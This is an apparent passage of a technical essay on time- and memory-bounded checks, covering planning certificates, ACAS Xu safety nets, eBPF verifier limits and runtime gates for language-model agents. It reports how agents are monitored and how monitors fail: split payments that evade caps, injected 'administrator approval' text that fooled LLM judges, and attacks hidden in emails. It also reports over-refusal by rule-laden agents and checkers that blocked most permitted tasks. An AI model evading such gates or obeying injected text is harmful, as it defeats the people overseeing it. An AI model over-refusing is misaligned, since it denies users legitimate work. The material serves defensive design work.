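A plan is its own certificate, because a checker can follow its steps and confirm that they reach the goal. Certificates that a problem has no plan, or that no better plan exists, are not as simple. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025, revised 2026) note that such certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case unless every problem in PSPACE has solutions that are quick to check (NP = PSPACE), which few computer scientists expect.

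Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, developed certificates that no plan costs less than a given amount. Suppose a robot stands in cell 0 of a corridor and has to reach cell 5. Each move takes it one cell forward or back and costs 1. The certificate can be a single inequality:

cost so far ≥ number of the current cell.

The checker must confirm three things. The inequality is true at the start, where both sides are 0. It stays true after any move, because a move adds 1 to the left side and at most 1 to the right. In cell 5, it requires a cost of at least 5. The checker has therefore established that no plan can cost less than 5, without examining any route. A certificate that no plan exists works the same way, except that its condition rules out the goal at any cost.

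Most problems have no known inequality this simple, so Dold and colleagues modified A* to write the certificate as it searches. The certificate lists each state that A* expanded and the cost of reaching it, along with an argument, based on the heuristic, that the remaining states cannot lead to a cheaper plan. They show that for two common types of heuristic, writing the certificate multiplies A*'s running time by at most a constant factor. The time to check a certificate grows polynomially with the combined size of the problem and the certificate.

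The certificate grows with the search, which makes both results less reassuring. Each expanded state needs an entry that covers every fact in the problem. If A* expands 100 million states and the problem has 100 facts, the certificate contains more than 10 billion terms, or more than 10 GB at one byte each. A planner could write the certificate to disk, but a gate with a deadline could not check it in time. Dold and colleagues give no measured times.

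Wang and Abdulaziz measured how often their system could prove that no plan exists in temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. Their system translates the problem into a network of timed automata, a standard model of machines with clocks. A fast but unverified program searches this network and writes a certificate, which a verified checker then confirms. They also proved the translation correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, because a mistake in the translation could make a valid certificate irrelevant to the original problem. The proof and the program take about 43,000 lines, and AI wrote nearly all of the 15,800 lines that deal with numerical quantities. Users still have to trust some unverified software, including the program that prepares the problem for translation.

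The test used 397 problems without a plan, each with a limit of 48 GiB of memory and 30 minutes. The system proved 75 of them unsolvable, ran out of time on 176, ran out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on 11. The best unverified tool proved 146 unsolvable. Memory therefore ran out both on these problems and on A*'s six, which did have plans.

Some of these problems are impossible for reasons that a person can explain in a sentence but the tools missed. In one group, an agent has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. Each match burns long enough to mend at most two fuses, and there are more than twice as many fuses as matches, so the agent can't mend them all. None of the six methods that Wang and Abdulaziz compared proved more than three of the group's nine problems unsolvable. Designers who expect to need proofs of impossibility may find it worthwhile to write down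 such arguments in advance for the checker to use.

### The ACAS Xu score table

Designers can avoid searching during operation by doing all the planning beforehand and storing the results, as with a precomputed shield. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, was designed this way. Its engineers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed a score for every instruction in every state. In flight, the system looks up the scores for its current state and chooses the instruction with the highest score. The five instructions are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict".

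The state consists of seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous instruction. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the raw table took hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing states in regions where the scores changed little. That left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took more than 2 GB. Existing avionics could have held a representation smaller than about 120 MB. Newer computers could hold the full table, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

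Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They penalised an error more heavily if it made the best instruction look worse or another look better. The network needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, and chose a different instruction from the table in 2% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table in more than 6% of states.

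The network saved memory but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer and would take longer on old avionics. With up to 30 other aircraft nearby, the system might need hundreds of evaluations within the one second between instructions. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft would be at similar heights. Only one has to run for each state, which is slightly faster than a table lookup. Together, the 45 networks take about as much memory as the single network.

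In a simulation of 10 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000 with the first set of small networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues then removed an abrupt jump in the scores that the networks had trouble reproducing, and trained the networks on the adjusted scores that the system uses in flight. This lowered the probability to 1.45 in 10,000, which is close enough to the table's that the difference could be chance. The final networks gave fewer alerts than the table but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

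Compressing the table into a neural network saved memory but made the system harder to verify. A program can read every entry in a table and confirm, for example, that the system always gives an alert when another aircraft is close. A network computes its scores for a continuous range of inputs, so a program cannot check them one by one. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulating millions of encounters cannot guarantee how the network will behave in every encounter, and they proposed formal verification as the next step. Researchers then adopted networks of this design as the standard collision-avoidance test for neural network verifiers.

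### Safety nets

A simpler way to make sure that a network agrees with a table is to compare them at every state and store the correct instruction wherever the network is wrong. At 0.6 milliseconds per state, one computer could compare all 120 million states in 20 hours. In flight, the system looks in the small table of corrections first and runs the network only if the state isn't there. This combination is called a safety net.

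A network with more mistakes needs a larger table, but the combined system gives the right instruction in every state that engineers compared. If the ACAS Xu network is wrong in 2% of 120 million states, the table needs about 2.4 million entries. Each entry uses 4 bytes to identify the state and 1 byte for the instruction, so the table takes up 12 MB, which is small enough to fit in the old avionics along with the network.

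In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They compared many network designs to find the smallest total size, and networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. These networks gave the right instruction in at least 97% of states. The safety net was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. Both safety nets fit in current avionics; a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

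Christensen and colleagues argue that this could make certification easier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence of how a system behaves under all the conditions in which it may operate, and a finite set of tests cannot provide that for a network alone. A safety net provides it by construction for every state in the table.

But real aircraft are rarely exactly in one of those states. An aircraft may be 1,030 feet away when the table has entries for 1,000 and 1,100, and the network could be right at both distances and wrong in between. An earlier safety net for part of ACAS Xu divided the range of inputs into 304,000 boxes and used neural network verifiers to check each box as a whole. This covers the states between grid points, but the study considered only one pair of speeds and aircraft already at similar heights. A system could instead round every measurement to the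 nearest grid point before using the safety net. But it would then lose the network's smoother transitions between states, which Julian and colleagues credit with avoiding some collisions that occurred with the table.

ACAS Xu also has to allow for sensor errors, so it averages each instruction's scores over several possible states and chooses the instruction with the best average. Matching the table's best instruction in each state doesn't guarantee the same choice after averaging, because the scores may still differ. A safety net for ACAS Xu would have to guarantee the scores to within a small error, which would probably require a larger table.

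The size of the table of corrections may also be a problem for the full systems. According to Christensen and colleagues, these systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as HCAS and VCAS. If the network were wrong in the same share of states, the table would grow by the same factor.

Even a perfect safety net only reproduces the original table. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, aircraft following that table still had a near mid-air collision in about one of every 6,800 encounters.

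## Choosing checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts mainly through tool calls, which are requests to other software to send an email, move money or edit a file. A gate on tool calls can usually take longer than a gate in a vehicle. An email can wait ten seconds for approval without harm, while a car at 15 m/s covers 150 metres in that time. Blocking is also usually a safe fallback. Ray points out that a blocked call has no outside effect, so it cannot make a history that complies with a safety property violate it. This argument covers only what the policy forbids, not other effects of blocking a call, such as prolonging a hospital's database outage.

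In other ways the agent's gate has the harder task. A steering command is a few numbers within known limits, but an email can be any length and go to anyone. Designers therefore cannot decide in advance whether to allow every possible email, as they can for positions on a grid when they build an offline shield. Many calls are also irreversible. A gate cannot recall an email once it is sent, whereas a car's gate may still be able to brake at the next decision if the car drifts towards a wall.

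How much time and memory a check needs depends mainly on the policy language, meaning the kinds of rules that designers can write. Ray gives the example of an assistant with three rules:

- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day.
- After the user revokes access, send nothing.
- Never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.

Checking the transfer rule takes an addition and a comparison, and checking the revocation rule takes one bit of memory. The email rule is much harder to check because the gate has to decide whether a text contains personal information. Ray assumes that only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can do that.

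### What a gate with registers and counters can enforce

Ray models the gate as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, a few registers and a set of counters. A register holds one piece of data, such as the logged-in user's name, and a counter holds a running total. Each action can change the state, the registers and the counters. The designer marks some states as bad, and the gate blocks any action that would lead to one.

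To enforce a policy, the gate must block every violation and leave every compliant sequence of actions unchanged. Ray proves that such a gate can do this exactly when the policy is a safety property and the machine can recognise every history that has not yet broken the policy. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions its rules depend on, so it covers the email rule only if the judge never makes a mistake.

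Some sensible rules fall outside this class, such as a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot reverse the payment. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Choosing at random or replacing the payment with another action doesn't help. Designers can instead use a safety property such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which needs only one bit of memory but still allows one payment to remain unconfirmed forever.

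### A daily transfer cap

Suppose the cap is $500 per recipient per day. The gate keeps a running total for each combination of recipient *k* and day *w*. It allows a transfer of *v* dollars if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ 500,

and it adds *v* to the total only if it allows the transfer.

| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $350 to Ana | $0 | $350 | allow |
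| Monday, $300 to Ben | $0 | $300 | allow |
| Monday, $250 to Ana | $350 | $600 | block |
| Monday, $150 to Ana | $350 | $500 | allow |
| Tuesday, $250 to Ana | $0 | $250 | allow |

The gate has to reject negative amounts, or a transfer of −$200 would make room for another $200. It also has to take the date from a clock the agent cannot control. Otherwise, the agent could label Monday's transfer as Tuesday's.

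The gate's memory grows in proportion to the number of recipients. An international bank account number has up to 34 characters, and the date and the total in cents fit into two bytes each, so an entry takes about 38 bytes. If the agent pays 10,000 recipients a day, the table grows by 380 kilobytes a day, or 139 megabytes a year. If the clock never goes backwards, the gate can delete each day's entries at midnight and keep the table to 380 kilobytes. Finding an entry takes little time even in a large table. If the entries are stored in order, the gate needs about 14 comparisons to search 10,000 entries and about 22 to search the 3.65 million that would accumulate in a year without deletion.

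An agent could still fill the memory by sending one cent to each of a million accounts, which would cost $10,000 and add 38 megabytes. The designer can prevent this by limiting the number of recipients per day. The per-recipient cap also lets the agent send a total of $5 million to 10,000 recipients, so most users would want a cap on the total as well. Each of these limits needs only one more counter.

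A small change to the rule can require much more memory. The daily cap allows $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the gate would have to store each transfer separately, because each one drops out of the total at a different time. If the agent makes 100 small transfers to each of 10,000 recipients within 24 hours, the gate has to store a million entries instead of 10,000.

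### Finding out whether a policy ever blocks anything

Before deployment, designers need to know whether a policy can ever block an action. A rule that never applies gives no protection. Moon and Varshney found an empty rule of this kind in their document-retrieval experiment. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it rules out at least one sequence of actions.

For some policy languages, no program can always determine whether a policy will ever block an action. Two counters are enough to cause this if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero, because a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, given suitable instructions. Ray turns any program for such a machine into a policy. Each time the agent takes a "tick" action, the gate carries out one instruction of the program, and it blocks the tick that would make the program halt. The policy therefore blocks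 something exactly when the program eventually halts, and no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Nobody can tell in advance whether this policy will ever block anything, but it is quick to enforce because the gate carries out only one instruction per action.

Ray also describes a more limited language for which the question is decidable in polynomial space (PSPACE). Its counters can only go up, and rules can compare a counter only with a fixed number. The language covers spending caps, rate limits, revocation and rules that require a login before access.

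The transfer cap shows why these restrictions help. Once a total exceeds $500, its exact size no longer matters, so the analysis can treat all larger totals as one value. Counting in cents, that leaves 50,002 possible values instead of infinitely many. Recipients don't affect one another, so if any sequence of transfers can break the cap, a sequence with a single recipient can. The analysis therefore needs to consider only one recipient, however many the agent will pay. A policy with ten interacting counters of this size, however, would have about 10<sup>47</sup> combinations. A program could search them without storing them all, but this could still take far too long.

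Comparing two counters brings the original problem back, because a policy can use the difference between two counters that only go up to imitate one that goes up and down. Raising one counter increases the difference, raising the other reduces it, and the difference is zero when they are equal. The useful rule "total refunds must never exceed total payments" compares two counters, so it falls outside Ray's language. A gate can enforce the rule with one comparison, but Ray's result does not guarantee that a program can analyse a policy containing it.

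### How long the checks take

Dantas and colleagues found in their August 2026 review that most systems for checking agents lack overhead measurements. Three systems from 2026 have published timings, but each figure covers a different part of the work.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to submit each action as a record with fixed fields and no free text. A monitor turns the record into a formula and combines it with the current totals and the rules. Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false values, then checks whether they can all be true together. If the agent has already transferred 350 of a permitted 500 and proposes 250 more, the total would exceed the limit, so the monitor blocks the transfer. This method is sound only if the record specifies every value that matters. If the record left the amount open, Z3 could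 find an amount that satisfies the rules, and the monitor could allow a transfer that breaks them.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which enforces rules about the order and number of calls, such as "no refund before approval". After each call, ContrAgent simplifies every rule to the part that still has to be satisfied, so it doesn't need to reread the history. Evaluating the rules therefore takes no longer late in a session than at the start.

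*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts from other developers. It uses a language model to translate the rules in a skill's documentation into a formal policy. The Z3 solver then checks the recorded sequence of calls against that policy.

| Check | What the time covers | Typical time | 99% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
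| Rules that look at one call alone | one decision | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Z3 monitor | one decision, solver only | 0.44 ms | 2.29 ms |
| ContrAgent | one call, including extracting the facts from it | 0.10 to 0.59 ms | 0.27 to 1.38 ms |
| VIGIL, check only | a whole recorded session | 0.27 s | not stated |
| VIGIL, complete | the same, plus reading the record and translating the rules | 4.38 s | not stated |
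| Language-model judge | one decision, including writing the full answer | 15.3 s | 180 s |

The typical times are averages, except for ContrAgent, where they are medians on three benchmarks. Wu and colleagues measured the single-call rules and the judge alongside their own monitor. Their comparison somewhat favours the monitor because its time excludes translating an action into a formula. But the judge took about 35,000 times as long, and translating a short record is unlikely to take long enough to close that gap. Over a task with 20 calls, the judge would add about five minutes and the solver about 9 milliseconds.

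None of these figures is a worst-case time, so all of these checks still need a timer. Wu and colleagues describe 2.29 milliseconds as the "absolute worst-case latency", but one check in a hundred took longer. The judge's 180 seconds is exactly three minutes, which suggests a time limit cut off the slowest answers.

VIGIL's 0.27 seconds covers a whole session, so it is hard to compare with the other times. In live use, VIGIL checks the calls so far before allowing the next one, so a long session involves many checks. If a rule requires one kind of call to come before another, the formula may have to cover every pair of calls, which means 4,950 pairs in a session of 100 calls. Translating the rules takes 4.05 seconds of the 4.38-second delay, but a deployment could translate them once per skill and store the result. Li and colleagues consider even the full delay acceptable for coding agents,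 whose ordinary commands take 4 to 6 seconds on average.

ContrAgent's timings show that the type of rule can affect checking time more than the number of rules. On a customer-service benchmark, ContrAgent evaluated 38 to 65 rules per call, and 99% of checks finished within 0.27 milliseconds. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails and web pages, it evaluated only 8 to 14 rules per call, but 99% of checks finished within 0.93 milliseconds. This is probably because those rules compare the values in each call with text the agent has read, which may be long.

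The rules that check each call separately are the fastest, but they cannot add up transfers. Wu and colleagues tested these rules, the judge and the Z3 monitor on attacks that split a forbidden payment into smaller ones or tried to raise the limit. The rules scored 50% with four of the five models that produced valid actions. The judge scored between 43% and 100%, depending on the model, and the Z3 monitor scored 100% with all five. A judge is therefore less reliable than a counter for enforcing a numerical cap, and it takes far longer.

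Xiao and colleagues also measured how much each approach interfered with legitimate work. They gave an agent customer-service tasks, some permitted by the company's rules and some forbidden.

| How the agent got its rules | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
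| A second language model checked each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent checked each call | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions worked less well as the number of rules grew. With ten or more rules, the agent refused so often that it completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

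ContrAgent adds 0.14 seconds per task, more than a thousand times its median time per check on this benchmark. Most of this delay must come from something other than the checks, perhaps the agent's attempts to recover after a refusal. A designer who adds up only the checking times would miss it.

### Proving the plan and checking the calls

A refusal can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) addresses this by verifying a complete plan before the agent makes any calls. The slow proof search happens during planning, so the gate only has to run a much simpler check.

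A language model first writes the plan as a kind of flowchart, in which each step calls a tool and the results determine the next step. Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used to verify their agent framework, then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

For example, an airline allows an agent to cancel a booking only within 24 hours of purchase, and only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. A draft plan looks up the booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks for completed flights. The language model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If no attempt passes every check, the agent uses the draft for which Dafny proved the most.

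The agent may also depart from a verified plan, so a gate checks each call at run time. The gate adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and evaluates the rules on that record. For example, before a cancellation, it searches the record for a check on the same booking that found no completed flights. With 100 earlier calls, it examines at most 100 entries. Dafny's task is harder because it must cover every result the tools could return, while the gate uses only the results they have already returned.

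Planning also makes it possible to check rules about future steps. The gate cannot guarantee that a confirmation will follow a payment, but Dafny can prove that the plan includes one on every path. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to see which steps could still complete the task.

Developers can reduce the work further by verifying common procedures once and reusing them. A plan that cancels a booking and refunds the customer can combine two verified procedures, and developers can then verify the plan using only what each procedure requires and guarantees.

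He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four language models. All of the system's runs followed the policy, compared with at most 93% for the other methods. On average, it completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative, and its completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher, depending on the model and benchmark.

Task success is the more informative result. The gate enforces the same rules that define conformance, so a 100% conformance rate mainly confirms that the gate works as designed. The increase in completed tasks suggests that planning ahead avoids much of the disruption that refusals cause.

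### Keeping a slow judge for the remaining cases

The main objection to all these fast checks is that they cover only what people can express as formal rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor proves only that an action breaks none of the listed rules, and that an agent can exploit gaps left by rules the designers forgot. Xiao and colleagues also say that harmful content needs a separate check.

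In experiments with these systems, formal checks failed when they could not observe the relevant steps or when a rule was mistranslated. VIGIL detected 69 of 72 sessions that broke a rule. In one of the three it missed, a script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check before the deletion, but VIGIL recorded the script as a single call and could not observe the steps inside it. VIGIL also wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless sessions. In one of these, the documentation restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it translated the rule, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

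On the benchmark of hidden attacks, most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. In some, the agent put the attacker's text in its reply to the user. A gate on tool calls cannot stop these attacks, however sophisticated its rules are.

Designers can reserve a slow judge for cases that fast rules cannot settle. For example, they can do this without weakening the email rule, which forbids sending personal information to anyone outside an approved list. If the recipient is on the list, the email complies whatever its text contains, so the gate can allow it after looking up one name. Only emails to other people need a judge to look for personal information. A designer who cannot accept the judge's errors could block all of those emails instead, but many of them would be harmless.

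The time this saves depends on how often the gate calls the judge. Agent-Sentry, a system from March 2026, calls its judge on 3.1% of decisions. If each call took 15.3 seconds, the average over all decisions would be about 0.47 seconds. Decisions sent to the judge would take as long as before, but a rare 15-second pause does no harm for most tool calls.

The harder problem is that judges make mistakes, and attackers can cause them. Ray added a short text to the descriptions that 11 judges assessed, claiming that an administrator had given approval. For eight of the judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The judge should therefore only be able to add refusals. If it could overrule the transfer cap, an attacker who persuaded it could take more than $500.

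A more cautious judge may block too much to be useful. Ray ran an agent through 949 test sessions. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of them. With a small language model as a cautious judge, attacks succeeded in 4, but the gate blocked 78% of all calls and the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. A different model with a more lenient setting blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed.

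Designers can use statistics to set how strict the judge is, but many don't have enough data. Ray's method sets the judge's threshold using examples of known violations. To keep the expected share of missed violations at or below 5%, it needs at least 19 examples, and with fewer it blocks everything. To limit the risk to 5% over a session of 20 calls, the simplest version allows only 0.25% per call, which requires at least 399 examples. The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the examples, but an attacker will try to make violations that don't.

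The gate still needs a rule for calls that the judge cannot settle in time. Most calls can wait, so the gate can hold the unsettled ones for a person to review, as long as there aren't too many. If an organisation's agents made 10,000 calls a day and the gate sent 3.1% of them to a person who spent a minute on each, the reviews would take just over five hours a day.

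## Enforcing the limits and testing them

A time or memory limit protects a system only if something stops the check when it reaches the limit and the system then refuses the action. Linux has enforced such a limit for years in its eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. Many of these programs process network traffic, like the packet filters that Necula and Lee checked in 1996. An approved program runs without slow checks along the way, so the verifier has to reject any program that might crash the machine, run forever or read forbidden memory.

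### How the eBPF verifier counts steps

eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes how the check works. The verifier goes through the program without running it and records the range of values that each register (a storage slot in the processor) could hold. At an if-statement it follows both branches. If a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path with a range of 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. Every instruction it processes adds one to a counter, including instructions it has already processed on another path. If the counter passes one million, the kernel rejects the program, so the verifier fails closed.

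The number of paths can double at every if-statement, so the verifier would often reach its limit without a shortcut called pruning. Suppose it has already approved everything after a certain instruction for values from 10 to 30. If another path reaches that instruction with values from 12 to 18, the verifier can stop following that path.

Pruning often doesn't help with loops, because the loop's counter has a new value on each pass. A loop that makes 1,000 passes over 1,000 instructions takes a million steps to verify, which is the whole budget, so the instruction that ends the program exceeds it. If every pass also doubled the number of paths, the verifier would reach the limit after about ten passes.

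The present limit dates from March 2019. In *bpf*, a message to other kernel developers, Starovoitov (2019) explained that the verifier had become much faster and could process a million instructions in about a tenth of a second on a typical computer, or about a second on a kernel with debugging features. The previous limit was 131,072 steps, and no program could contain more than 4,096 instructions. Starovoitov removed the size limit for administrators because it confused people: a program with only a few hundred instructions could still run out of steps. The 4,096-instruction limit still applies to ordinary users, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

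Cree (2017), in *bpf/verifier*, had already raised the limit from 98,304 to 131,072 after the verifier began tracking values more precisely. More precise ranges are less likely to fall within earlier ones, so pruning became less effective, and some programs that used to pass would have failed under the old limit. Cree hoped to lower the limit again, but two years later it rose nearly eightfold. The limit could rise in Linux because a user can wait a little longer for a program to load. The deadline for a car's gate can't be extended in the same way, because it depends on the braking distance.

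### Programs that outgrow the limit

*Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reported that most programs would never reach the limit of a million steps, although developers of large projects such as the networking software Cilium regularly had to adjust their code. Zingerman (2026) warned in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* that even modest nested loops can reach the limit. For example, if an outer loop runs 100 times and each pass runs a 100-instruction inner loop 100 times, the total is a million steps.

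Programmers can rewrite such code so that the verifier needs fewer steps to check it. They can pass the body of the loop to a kernel function called `bpf_loop`, which repeats it, or put repeated code into a "global" function, which the verifier checks once however often the program calls it. If a program calls a 5,000-instruction function from 300 places, checking every call takes 1.5 million steps, while checking the function once takes about 5,000. But the verifier assumes nothing about the values passed to a global function, so the function may need extra tests of its inputs.

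A third option is to split the program into several that run one after another. The kernel verifies each part separately, with a new budget of a million steps. Starovoitov reported that some users were already chaining programs up to the maximum of 32 jumps. Verifying 32 programs could take 32 million steps, or about three seconds at the 2019 speed. A gate that limits each check therefore also needs to limit how many checks one agent can request.

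Some applications looked for the limit by trial and error. They set a constant in the program to 100, tried to load the program, and reduced the constant until the kernel accepted it. This fits as much work as possible into one program, but leaves it so close to the limit that a slightly less efficient verifier would reject it. The number of steps can also change in unexpected ways. Starovoitov noted that adding instructions for debugging sometimes made the verifier accept a program, while removing code made it reject one.

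Updates to the verifier can therefore break programs that nobody has changed. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that this does happen with new kernels, and that one developer had "a bunch" of different verifiers in production and wanted to reduce them to two or three.

Zingerman's experiment, which changes how the verifier handles loops, shows that an improvement can affect programs unevenly. If a counter goes from 0 to 999, the new method gives it the whole range at the start, checks the loop body for all those values at once, and stops when a second pass finds nothing new. A loop body of 1,000 instructions then takes about 2,000 steps to check instead of a million.

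Zingerman compared the two versions of the verifier on 6,705 programs, 382 of which needed more than 10,000 steps. For 89 of these, the number of steps fell by more than half, and by as much as 96%. But for four versions of one program, the number of steps increased by 5 to 11 times the original count, and the new verifier rejected 38 programs that the old one had accepted. Five of them reached the million-step limit, and the other 33 failed early for other reasons. Designers should rerun a full set of real inputs before they update a verifier, and check individual results as well as the average.

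A "limit reached" verdict alone gives a programmer little help in fixing the code. eddyz87 (May 2026) proposed in *bpf* that the kernel also report which chains of function calls used the most steps.

### Programs that need a proof instead of more steps

The verifier would reject some safe programs even with an unlimited number of steps. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte area of memory. The first record has length *n*, and the second can use only the remaining 800 − *n* bytes, so the two always fit. But the verifier stores a separate range of 0 to 800 for each length. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

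*Prove It to the Kernel*, a 2025 research paper, proposed solving this with proof-carrying code. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, offered the system to kernel developers as the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF. When the verifier can't prove a step is safe, it pauses and sends the exact question to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof, the kernel checks it, and the verifier continues. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected.

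Most proofs are small, but the largest was 8.4 MB and took up to about three seconds to check, thirty times as long as the verifier took for a million steps in 2019. A system that accepts proofs therefore needs a separate budget for checking them.

Sun's tests found no memory errors in BCF's proof checker. Cai and colleagues then tried to prove the checker correct and found 13 bugs, including some memory errors. Two proof rules accepted any equation. Another ignored that computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, which makes 64 × 2 equal −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Cai and colleagues used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any safety condition, true or false.

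Their replacement, Keel, has a Lean proof that it accepts only valid certificates and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of the input. Keel enforces these limits with two counters, one for work and one for memory. It sets both according to the input's size and subtracts from them before each loop, table search or memory request whose time or memory use depends on the input. If a counter would fall below zero, Keel rejects the certificate.

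The counters also made the time limit easier to prove. Keel stores logical terms in a hash table, which is usually fast but becomes slow if many entries map to the same place. An attacker could design a certificate to cause this. Normally, the proof would have to show that such collisions stay rare. Keel instead counts one unit against the budget for every extra place it searches, so a certificate with many collisions runs out of budget sooner.

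None of the 1,891 test certificates ran out of budget, and removing the counters made the ten largest checks only 2% faster in total. The counters slow checking so little that most proof checkers should have them. The theorem limits only the number of abstract steps, so designers still need to measure how long those steps take on their own hardware.

### Steps or seconds

A limit on steps, like Lean's heartbeat limit, gives the same verdict for the same input on fast and slow computers, as long as the verifier's version and settings are the same. Only a wall-clock limit, which measures real elapsed time, directly protects a deadline, but it can give different verdicts for the same input if another program is using the processor.

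Steps can differ greatly in how long they take. Starovoitov says that specially designed programs could once take the verifier several seconds, even though the limit was only 131,072 steps. Two seconds for that many steps is an average of 15 microseconds per step, compared with 0.1 microseconds for the improved verifier.

A program could slow down each step by making the verifier store a huge number of states, because the verifier then had to search a long list whenever it returned to an instruction. An earlier change, also by Starovoitov (*bpf*), allows at most 64 stored states per instruction. The verifier doesn't reject a program that exceeds this number, but it may have to repeat more work. Those repetitions count as steps, so a malicious program reaches the main limit sooner instead of using time that the counter doesn't measure.

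CPU time is a compromise that counts only the time a program spends running on a processor. The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) uses it to compare tools. According to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, the 2026 competition reduced the limit for checking a certificate of a program's correctness from 15 minutes of CPU time to 5. A checker that keeps four processor cores busy uses up those 5 minutes in 75 seconds of real time, while one that waits for the processor can take much longer than 5 minutes.

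| Limit | Same verdict on every run? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | yes, with the same verifier and settings | slow steps or waiting can make the verdict late |
| CPU time | not always | waiting can make the verdict late |
| Wall-clock time | no | an action may pass on one run and time out on the next |

The solver Z3 has both a timeout in milliseconds and a "resource limit" on the number of steps it takes. It is usually best to set the step limit to run out first and keep the timer as a backup. Suppose a check is allowed 0.2 seconds and the slowest computer in use always completes at least 5 million steps per second. A limit of 700,000 steps would stop the check after at most 0.14 seconds. If the 0.2-second timer expired, engineers would know that something unusual had slowed the computer.

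Neither kind of limit controls memory, which needs its own cap.

### Testing on the real hardware

Engineers should measure checking times on the computer that will run the gate, with all its other software running, and record the slowest times as well as the average. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that returned 99% of its replies within 497 milliseconds in a test with 20 simultaneous requests. On the production computer, the gate met a requirement of 10 milliseconds for the same percentage. A designer who used either figure for the other situation would be wrong by a factor of about fifty. The gate also slowed down in a brief test with 100 simultaneous requests.

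Ordinary inputs rarely cause the longest checks, so testers need to build difficult ones. For a verifier that follows paths, these include nested loops and long series of if-statements with values that prevent pruning. For a checker of tool calls, they include very long texts and histories. Testers should look especially for work that the step counter doesn't count. They can also alter existing inputs at random, as Cai and colleagues did to create 64 million certificates. Keel didn't crash, hang or leak memory on any of them. The slowest inputs are worth keeping and rerunning after every update.

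To test what happens when memory runs out, engineers can make the first memory request fail, then rerun the check with the second one failing, and so on. Each run should end in a refusal. Cai and colleagues' proof is stronger than these tests because it covers every possible pattern of failed requests. Engineers should also lower the memory cap until the operating system kills the gate. A killed gate can't send a refusal, so the rest of the system has to treat silence as a refusal, and the fallback controller has to keep running.

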